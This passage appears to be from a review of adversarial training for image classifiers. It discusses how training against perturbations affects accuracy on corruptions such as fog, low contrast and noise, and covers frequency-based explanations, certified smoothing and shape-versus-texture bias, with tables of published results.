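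Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks against the worst image within a given LPIPS distance, to make them resist unfamiliar kinds of attack. On ImageNet-100, their network classified 32.5% of images correctly whichever of five attacks was used, including ones that shift pixels or change colours, though they had trained it against none of the five. The figure was 0.5% for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 12.3% for those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

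Kireev and colleagues tested one of Laidlaw's ImageNet-100 networks on unfamiliar corruptions, and it scored 45.2%, below the 47.5% of their own smaller standard network. At the highest severity it scored higher, at 29.1% against 25.4%. Its clean accuracy was only 71.5%, against 86.6%, and Laidlaw's team had chosen its radius with attacks in mind, so the result may have the same problem as the earlier studies.

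The perceptual search is also slow, because a neural network defines the limit on the attacker, and keeping an image within that limit takes many extra computations. Kireev's group simplified the search with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which lets the attacker directly alter the activity inside the network by up to a fixed amount in each of several layers. No actual image needs to produce the altered activity, which removes the difficult constraint, so a single gradient step is enough. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, compared with 9.4 for a fast version of Laidlaw's method and 0.8 for standard training.

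RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, slightly ahead of ℓ2 training on both. Three repeated runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the small lead there is probably real. But RLAT did not improve accuracy on the weak spots, fog and low contrast, where it scored 76.7% and 62.6%, both about a point below ℓ2 training.

### Random noise and mixed alterations

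Researchers can also train a classifier to handle corruptions by adding altered images to its training, without any attacker. Random Gaussian noise is the simplest alteration, but the results depend heavily on how they use it. In an image with thousands of values, nearly all noise vectors of standard deviation σ have almost the same length, σ√d, where d is the number of values. For σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, that length is about 2.8. A network trained only on such images learns to handle changes of that length, and Kireev's group found that it did worse on both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem. Leaving half the training images clean and retuning σ raised the noise-trained network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

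*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that the strong noise training described in the previous section raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. But ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise. Without the benchmark's three noise types, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, less than half the overall gain. This result is still much better than that of ordinary adversarial training on the same benchmark.

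The same researchers then made the noise adversarial. They trained a small generator network to turn random numbers into the kind of noise that most confuses the classifier, while the classifier learned to resist it. The generator controls the general type of noise but cannot tailor a perturbation to each image. To keep the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise, they used old generators for a fifth of the training images. When the generator could make neighbouring pixels vary together, the classifier scored 50.4% on ImageNet-C and 47.0% when the noise corruptions were excluded. The 47.0% is no better than the score with tuned Gaussian noise, though the classifier did improve on snow, which the generated noise resembles.

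AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture, reached 48.3% on ImageNet-C. With the noise corruptions excluded, it reached 50.4%, better than either noise method. Its effects on individual corruption types differ from those of adversarial training. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, found that AugMix cut a CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 10.0% to 6.3% in fog and from 17.2% to 6.3% in low contrast. AugMix's designers left out AutoAugment's contrast and brightness operations to avoid training on the test corruptions. Some overlap may remain, since one AugMix operation reduces the number of colour levels and produces images that look like JPEG compression.

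Kireev and colleagues added RLAT to several of these methods. Among the methods in the table, DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network with randomly distorted internals, and stylised training repaints some photographs in other visual styles. The consistency penalty makes a network produce similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | With RLAT | ImageNet-100-C | With RLAT |
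|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other method | 74.6% | 84.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepAugment | 85.3% | 87.8% | – | – |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 88.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6% | 89.6% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Stylised training | – | – | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial noise training | – | – | 57.7% | 58.3% |

RLAT helped in every case, so adversarial training contributes something that the other methods lack. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain from RLAT shrank from 9.5 points to 1 as the other method got better. AugMix alone beat RLAT alone on both datasets.

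Some recent work does not change the training images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that a network's first layers respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images early in training, and less consistently later. Partway through training, they reset those layers to an earlier state and then updated them only slowly. This raised a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%, and to 46.5% with an improved training recipe. Both results are below what AugMix and tuned noise had reached years before.

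### Worst cases of other kinds

Adversarial training doesn't have to work on pixels. Calian and colleagues gave the attacker control of an image-to-image network, a program that takes in a picture and normally returns a close copy. The attacker changes the program's parameters by a limited proportion, so that the picture it returns causes the largest possible loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\nu} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

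Here c is the image-to-image network, φ its original parameters, δ the attacker's change to them, and ν the limit on that change relative to the size of the parameters. The formula is Mądry's with a different set of permitted changes, including shifts of colour across the whole picture as well as local ones.

On CIFAR-10-C, average error fell from 25.2% to 12.5%, and error fell on all 15 corruptions. It fell from 10.0% to 8.8% on foggy images and from 17.2% to 11.0% on low-contrast ones, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 95.8% to 96.2%. Training on worst cases therefore doesn't by itself make a network do worse on foggy images. The outcome depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Calian and his co-authors found that their image-to-image networks could closely imitate most of the nine benchmark corruptions they tested. The attacker could therefore make changes similar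 to those in the test, though no one had specified which changes it should produce.

The resulting network had little protection against ordinary attacks. Its adversarial accuracy was 44.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, where the standard network's was 0.9%, but it fell to 5.9% at 4/255. Calian's group combined the method with DeepAugment and AugMix, rather than with pixel-based adversarial training, and the average error on CIFAR-10-C fell to 7.8%. On ImageNet at reduced resolution, a similar combination lowered mCE from 82.4 to 67.4, but clean accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 67.3%.

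A more direct approach is to train the classifier on adversarially chosen changes in weather. A generator learns from examples how to add snow or rain to a picture, and the attacker searches for the version that most increases the classifier's error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on traffic signs in snow. Between the second and fifth levels of severity, classifiers trained with a generator lost 20 to 25 points of accuracy, while those trained without one lost nearly 40.

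*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tests whether searching for the worst case is worthwhile by comparing it with adding random snow or rain from the same generator. In the heaviest snow, the random version scored 76.1% and the adversarial one 75.8%. Standard training and ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 both scored below 70%, and AugMix, without its usual consistency penalty, scored about 55%. The search helped in the heaviest rain, where the best adversarial version scored 70.2% and the best random one 66.1%, a statistically significant difference. ℓ∞ training scored 54.0% in that rain, below the 57.9% of standard training. The study covers one dataset, two kinds of weather and a small network, and it tested the weather-trained classifiers on the same kind of weather they were trained on.

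Training of that sort can also make a model worse on clear images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports on a drone detector trained on a mixture of clear and randomly fogged images. It beat the ordinary detector at every level of fog but did 9.1% worse under clear skies. In heavy fog it scored 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was better than the ordinary detector's 0.022 but still close to useless.

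## Why would noise resistance come at the expense of fog and contrast?

Adversarial training tends to make CIFAR-10 networks better at classifying noisy images and worse at classifying images with fog or low contrast, although the attacker in training adds neither random noise nor fog. Simple geometry explains much of the gain on noise. The main explanation for the losses is that adversarial training changes whether a network relies on coarse or fine patterns in an image. Good evidence supports this explanation, but it fails at least one direct test.

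### Distance to an error and accuracy in noise

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates the images it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Ford and colleagues started with the simplest case, a flat boundary at distance d from a clean image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every pixel value independently, but only movement at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across it. Movement in that one direction is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is therefore the chance that a single Gaussian variable exceeds d. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, this gives the formula from the first section:

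$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error was 0.23 away and a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image was 5.54 away. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise. The gap comes from the large number of pixel values. With only three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the error.

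The formula also shows why moving the boundary farther from an image should help in noise. If training doubles the distance to the boundary, from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate at the same noise level falls from 1% to about 2 in a million.

Ford and his co-authors found that most test images came close to the prediction, even though real decision boundaries are not flat. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest image labeled "miniature poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that would accept any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labeled a kind of lemur. So the formula can overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction,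 because its errors were further away than its accuracy in noise implied.

The formula does not cover fog, and Ford and colleagues wrote that the relationship is "more complicated" for corruptions other than noise. Noise spreads its changes evenly over all 3,072 directions, so hardly any of the movement is towards the boundary. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together, and in much the same way from one picture to the next. Kireev and colleagues found that the most severe fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average of 10.2. If a fortieth of that movement is towards a boundary 0.23 away, the image crosses it. Training could move the boundary several times further out and still make fog more harmful, if it also turned the boundary so that fog moved images more directly towards it.

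### Coarse and fine patterns

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each wave has a width, an orientation, a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and describe overall shading, while the narrowest stripes, which alternate from one pixel to the next, describe fine texture. Adding all the waves together gives back the original image exactly. Filtering the image means leaving some of them out. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, and a high-pass filter keeps the narrow ones.

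In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the narrow ones. To measure how each corruption changes these waves, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and averaged the strength of each wave in the difference over many images. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph does. Blur removes fine detail, so it mainly changes the narrow waves. Fog and low contrast mainly change the broad waves. Halving the contrast halves every wave, which changes the broad waves most because they are the strongest.

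Yin and his co-authors proposed that adversarial training and training on random noise both teach a network to ignore fine patterns and rely more on coarse ones. Such a network would handle noise and many kinds of blur well, but it would have less other information to use when fog changes the coarse patterns.

Fine patterns help standard networks classify images. In the filtering experiment described in the first section, a network given only the finest detail reached more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet, although Yin's group had to stretch the pixel values before a person could see anything in the pictures. Another network, given only the coarsest information, was right more than 30% of the time from photographs reduced to a few globs of colour.

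The fine patterns are useful but faint. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 levels can easily overwrite a faint texture but can do little to the shading of a whole picture. Adversarial training should therefore make a network rely less on these patterns. Yin and his co-authors thought the patterns were probably related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

### Disturbing one frequency at a time

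For CIFAR-10, Yin's group drew what they called Fourier heat maps to find out which frequencies each network is sensitive to.

1. Choose a single wave and scale it to an ℓ2 norm of 4.
2. Add it to or subtract it from each colour channel of a test image, choosing at random, and repeat for 1,000 images.
3. Record the network's error rate as a coloured square, at a position that stands for the wave's frequency and orientation. The lowest frequencies go in the centre.
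4. Repeat for every other wave.

The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and one trained on Gaussian noise were much more accurate at high frequencies, but slightly worse than the standard network at the very lowest ones. An ImageNet network trained on noise showed the same pattern. The researchers did not draw a map for an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

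Yin and colleagues then disturbed many frequencies at once. They generated random noise, kept only the waves in a chosen band, and rescaled the result to an ℓ2 norm of 8. The standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies (a three-by-three block), but it did far worse than both when the noise contained only high frequencies. Because the disturbance was equally large in every band, these results are direct evidence of a trade-off between frequencies.

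In another test, without an attacker or noise, Yin's group trained networks that received every image through a filter, which forced them to rely on one part of the spectrum. The table compares these networks with standard ones.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
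| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% |

Removing fine detail produced much the same pattern as adversarial training does on CIFAR-10, with gains on noise and glass blur and losses in fog and low contrast. The high-pass filter on ImageNet did the reverse, raising accuracy in fog by 7 points while lowering it by 1 point on clean images. Some of that gain may arise simply because a filter that removes broad waves also removes part of the fog.

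The attacks also shift in frequency. PGD's perturbations had more fine detail than photographs when it attacked the standard CIFAR-10 network, but a spectrum like that of the photographs when it attacked the adversarially trained one. But the heat maps show that standard networks make errors at almost every frequency, which is why defences that remove fine detail with JPEG compression have failed. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (Tan, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) describes earlier work in which attacks confined to low frequencies still succeeded.

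The pattern is also less extreme on larger photographs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of attacks on three ImageNet models, one of which was adversarially trained. Attacks on the standard model, a vision transformer, had less high-frequency content than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but the most middle-frequency content of the three. On ImageNet, adversarial training may therefore suppress medium-width patterns more than very fine ones.

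### Training on noise that resembles fog

Frequency alone doesn't explain which corruptions a network resists, because training on low-frequency noise can make it less accurate in fog. Yin and his co-authors measured how strongly fog changes each wave on average, then generated random noise, which they called fog noise, with the same strength at each frequency. A CIFAR-10 network trained on this noise became more resistant to single low-frequency waves, as they expected, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity.

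| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

In the most severe fog, the network lost 28 points and did about as badly as Mądry's adversarially trained network, which scored 44.2%. A network whose heat map shows resistance to low-frequency disturbances can therefore still fail in fog, so the heat maps alone can't explain why adversarially trained networks fail there.

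Yin and his co-authors suggested that this happens because most of the information in photographs is in the broad waves. Accuracy falls much faster when a filter removes these than when it removes the narrow ones. A network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but it cannot learn to ignore shading. This may explain why training on fog noise does not make a network immune to fog, but it does not explain why the network became so much worse on fog than one with no such training.

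Part of the answer may be that fog noise matches only the strength of the waves in real fog. In real fog, the waves line up to form a continuous haze, which lightens the picture and reduces its contrast. Fog noise combines them at random, so it is as likely to darken a region as to lighten it. Two disturbances can have the same average spectrum but look quite different, so training a network on one won't necessarily help it handle the other.

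Tan and his co-authors found that strength and position also have separate effects in adversarial training. They combined the wave strengths of an adversarial image with the wave positions of the clean original. They then trained networks on a mixture of these images and clean ones. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, attacked using PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The corruption score is for the highest severity.

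| Training images | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1% | 0.2% | 79.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | 86.1% | 45.7% | 79.5% |
| Clean and recombined | 91.3% | 28.7% | 82.4% |

Training on the recombined images made classifiers somewhat less resistant to attack than training on ordinary adversarial images, but more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Tan and colleagues averaged their results over all the corruptions, so these scores do not show whether the method avoids the loss of accuracy in fog.

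AutoAugment, like some of the methods in the previous section, can improve accuracy on both noise and fog. Yin's group tested it on CIFAR-10 without its contrast and brightness operations. AutoAugment raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog, from 82.3% to 95.3% in low contrast and from 67.7% to 78.3% on shot noise. It did worse than standard training only on pixelation. But the heat maps showed that the AutoAugment network was still weaker than the standard one at some frequencies.

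### Guaranteed robustness in bad weather

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, so their robustness does not depend on the strength of the attack used to test them. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against and masks them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built an ImageNet classifier this way with a guaranteed accuracy of 49% against any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 127/255, or about 0.5.

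If the classifier gives the most frequent answer with probability p_A and the next most frequent with probability p_B, no perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the result:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

In practice, researchers estimate p_A by sampling and set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is Ford's formula with 1 − p_A as the error rate μ. Ford's formula gives the distance to a flat boundary, but here the same value is a guaranteed minimum distance to a boundary of any shape. If σ = 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.58.

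The guarantee covers small changes to whatever image the classifier receives. If that image is already foggy, the classifier may give a wrong answer, or its answers on the noisy copies may agree less often, which makes the radius smaller. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) measured both effects with the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero. They grouped the benchmark's corruptions by frequency. The high-frequency group contains noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, the middle group contains blur and elastic distortion, and the low-frequency group contains fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast.

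The table gives the average radius for three ways of training the underlying classifier. All three include Gaussian noise, and two add a consistency penalty like the one used with AugMix.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-10, low | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, high | ImageNet, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.155 |
| With consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.220 |
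| With penalty and FourierMix | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.375 | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.242 |

With noise training alone, low-frequency corruptions shrank the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet, compared with 6% and 36% for high-frequency corruptions. Two more elaborate training methods, one of which adds adversarial training, had the same weakness, and so did a different type of guarantee that does not use smoothing. In heat maps, the certified radius was also smallest at low and middle frequencies. The guarantees remain valid in fog, but they cover much smaller changes, and the prediction they protect is often wrong.

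Sun's group designed FourierMix to correct this imbalance. Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency, so it swamps the weak, narrow waves in a photograph and barely affects the strong, broad ones. FourierMix instead changes the strength of every wave by a similar proportion and shifts each one slightly. It then mixes the result with copies of the picture altered by simple geometric changes such as rotation.

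The method helps, but much of the improvement over noise training comes from the consistency penalty. On ImageNet's low-frequency corruptions, the penalty alone raised the radius from 0.155 to 0.220, and adding FourierMix raised it to 0.242. AugMix with the same penalty reached 0.238. FourierMix also slightly reduced the radius on high-frequency corruptions. On CIFAR-10, a more elaborate penalty avoided this reduction and raised the low-frequency radius to 0.384. Sun and colleagues still describe the gap between high and low frequencies as an open problem.

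### Later tests of the frequency explanation

Yin's group had no adversarially trained ImageNet network, so it was unclear whether such networks ignore fine detail in larger photographs. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ImageNet networks that share the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. They measured each network's accuracy on filtered test images as a fraction of its accuracy on unfiltered ones. The adversarially trained networks could recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone, which confirms the part of the explanation about ignoring fine detail.

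Even the network that relied most on high frequencies recognised, on average, only 9% of images from them alone. Yin's group reported 50%, but they had trained their network on the filtered pictures. Fine detail therefore contains enough information to classify half of the photographs, but networks with ordinary training use only a little of it.

The link between frequency and robustness was weaker. Across all 48 networks, reliance on low frequencies correlated with resistance to attack, but not meaningfully with accuracy on corrupted images. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that relied more on low frequencies did worse on corrupted images. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over many corruptions and included a set of naturally difficult photographs, so gains on noise and losses on fog could have cancelled out. Their results rule out low-frequency reliance as a general measure of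 robustness, but provide little evidence about fog in particular.

A correlation can't show that a change in frequency reliance causes a change in accuracy. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, tried to alter the reliance directly. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the network most, and took its Fourier transform. For a single row of the result, with strengths M₁ to M_l from the lowest frequency to the highest, their measure is

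$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where the exponents α fall evenly from 1 to −1. B is large when the network is most sensitive to broad waves. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded either high or low values of B, and applied it to CIFAR-10 networks trained against a single-step attack. The last column gives an ordinary PGD-trained network for comparison.

| Test images | Pushed to high frequencies | No push | Pushed to low frequencies | PGD training |
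|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2% | 84.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Fog | 67.2% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Contrast | 50.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9% | 69.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Accuracy moved in the directions that Yin's explanation predicts, but the differences between the first two columns are only about as large as their reported spreads, which are about 4 points in fog and 5 to 7 on Gaussian noise. Also, single-step training without any push failed to make the network resistant to attack (0.01% accuracy against PGD), while the push to low frequencies raised this accuracy to 46.3%. The loss in fog could therefore have come from whatever made adversarial training start to work, with the change in frequency as a side effect.

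When Chan and colleagues pushed a network toward low frequencies without adversarial training, its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 48.7% to 54.3%. Accuracy on clean and foggy images stayed about the same, and accuracy on low-contrast images fell by less than 2 points. A network can evidently rely somewhat less on fine detail without doing worse in fog.

Their results for brightness also fit poorly with the frequency explanation. By their measure, brightness is almost as low-frequency a corruption as contrast and fog. Yet the PGD-trained network was only 3 points less accurate on brightened images than on clean ones, compared with 23 points in fog and 38 in low contrast. Another possible explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, while brightening leaves most of them intact. If contrast falls to a fifth, a difference of 40 levels becomes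 one of 8, which is the size of change that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore. Chan's experiments did not test this explanation.

More recent evidence comes from networks without adversarial training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks in which texture matters more than an object's outline, such as identifying fabrics, types of ground and diseased tissue. Standard networks trained on these tasks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, although the higher ones were more informative. Even the mildest fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild blur made little difference. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images improved accuracy by up to 40% in fog and up to 10% on ordinary images.

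This supports the idea that reliance on coarse patterns makes a network vulnerable to fog, whatever caused the reliance. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the researchers removed the low frequencies after adding the fog, which would have taken out much of the fog. On CIFAR-10, Şirin and colleagues found that standard networks used a wider range of frequencies and that mild fog did them little harm.

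The frequency explanation also implies that training on one high-frequency corruption should help with others. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Despite the title, their training used no adversarial attacks. They took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but had almost no effect on accuracy on noisy images. Training on noise likewise had almost no effect on accuracy on blurred images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in either case.

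Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption because a blurred picture contains mostly broad waves, whereas Yin's group called it high-frequency because blur removes fine detail. On Yin's definition, training on blur should have taught the transformer to rely less on fine detail and so made it more robust to noise, but its robustness to noise did not improve. The extra training was brief, though, perhaps too brief to change what the network relied on. Gao's group found that the network's internal responses to clean and blurred pictures were about as similar before the extra training as after it.

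## What do adversarially trained models rely on instead?

Adversarially trained networks rely on broad patterns in an image, such as the outline of a dog or the lawn behind it. Gilmer and Hendrycks would be right to call these patterns superficial if people don't use them to recognise the object, or if the patterns can change while the object stays the same, as when the dog is on a beach instead of a lawn. A network may rely on patterns that are superficial in one of these senses but not the other.

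### Shape against texture

The case that adversarial training improves a network's features starts from a reported flaw in standard networks, their reliance on texture over shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested for this using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, so the answer "cat" indicates shape and "elephant" indicates texture. In this cue-conflict test, people go by shape about 99% of the time. When Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave the test to 76 networks, most went by shape in only 10 to 20% of pictures.

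Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training moves networks towards shape. They trained ResNet-18 networks against several attacks on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, and on Tiny ImageNet. They did not make the two cues compete. Instead, they damaged one at a time in the test pictures:

- Stylising repaints a picture in the style of a random painting, which destroys texture but keeps the main outlines.
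- Saturation pushes every pixel value towards black or white, which wipes out texture but keeps edges.
- Patch shuffling cuts a picture into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which keeps texture but breaks up shapes.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images, so Zhang and Zhu added a control, an "underfit" network with ordinary training and similarly low accuracy. Except for the clean scores, the table counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the change. The adversarially trained networks were trained on perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

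| Test pictures | Caltech-256, standard | Caltech-256, underfit | Caltech-256, adversarially trained | Tiny ImageNet, standard | Tiny ImageNet, underfit | Tiny ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83% | 69% | 66% | 72% | 60% | 54% |
| Stylised | 17% | 10% | 20% | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| Fully saturated | 20% | 23% | 52% | 2% | 3% | 34% |
| Shuffled, 2×2 grid | 85% | 76% | 58% | 67% | 59% | 41% |
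| Shuffled, 4×4 grid | 52% | 33% | 20% | 25% | 24% | 16% |

The adversarially trained networks did better without texture and worse without shape, and the comparison with underfit networks rules out low clean accuracy as the whole reason. But the stylised result on Caltech-256 is weaker than it looks, because the adversarially trained network started with fewer correctly classified pictures. The standard network classified about 14% of all test pictures correctly both before and after stylising, compared with about 13% for the adversarially trained one. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 5% and 10%, a clear gain for adversarial training.

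Saturation produced the largest gains, though shape may not be the reason. Saturation increases the differences between pixels, and adversarially trained networks learn to ignore small differences. When Zhang and Zhu moved the pixel values towards mid-grey instead, the advantage largely disappeared. At one setting on Caltech-256, the standard network kept 57% of its correct answers, the underfit network 63% and the adversarially trained one 53%. The outlines in such a picture are faint but still there, so adversarially trained networks seem to need strong contrast as well as shape.

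Other research also makes the shift towards shape seem less deep. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks become more shape-biased, but that their hidden units have no strong bias towards either shape or texture and mostly detect low-level features. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images substantially reduces texture bias, even without adversarial training. Adversarial training may reduce texture bias in the same way, by making fine texture unreliable.

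### A challenge to the texture finding

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the starting point of this argument with three objections to the cue-conflict test. The "texture" in its pictures includes colour and fragments of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, so the texture's category takes up more of the picture. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them favour shape.

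Burgert and his co-authors damaged one cue at a time, as Zhang and Zhu had done, and tested 20 people and 12 networks on the same pictures in 16 categories. Cutting a picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted overall shape, and using a 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges reduced texture. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with text.

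| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks like the standard ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, because disrupting local shape hurt that network far more than suppressing texture did. But their methods removed more of the shape than of the texture. In their own check, the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, as they acknowledge. The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy under smoothing, while people lost almost none, so the network still depended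 on texture more than people did.

None of the 12 networks had adversarial training, so the study bears on it only indirectly. Still, it undermines the claim that standard networks rely on texture and adversarial training shifts them towards shape. Zhang and Zhu's measurements are less affected because they don't depend on cue conflict. Their 2×2 shuffle leaves local shape mostly intact, and it hurt the adversarially trained networks much more than the standard ones, so those networks do seem to depend more on the overall arrangement of the picture. It is less certain that they are independent of texture, because stylising a picture also changes its colours and some of its local contours.

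### Gradients that people can read

Researchers can also use gradients to map which pixels most affect a network's output. Zhang and Zhu averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each picture to make the maps clearer. Judging by eye, they found that the maps for standard networks were still mostly scattered specks, while those for adversarially trained networks were sparse and followed the contours of the object, even in stylised pictures.

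Earlier work had found related differences. When Tsipras and his co-authors made large changes to a picture to fool an adversarially trained network, the picture began to look like the wrong category to people too. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes another experiment, in which researchers approximately reconstructed a picture from an adversarially trained network's internal activity. This does not work for standard networks without extra constraints on the reconstruction.

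These results are good evidence that adversarially trained networks respond to features people can see, but weaker evidence that those features are the right ones. Adversarial training directly penalises large responses to faint changes in pixels, so it should remove specks from the gradient even if the network relies on the wrong features. A gradient map that highlighted a lawn in the background would be just as easy to read as one that highlighted the object.

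### Better features for new tasks

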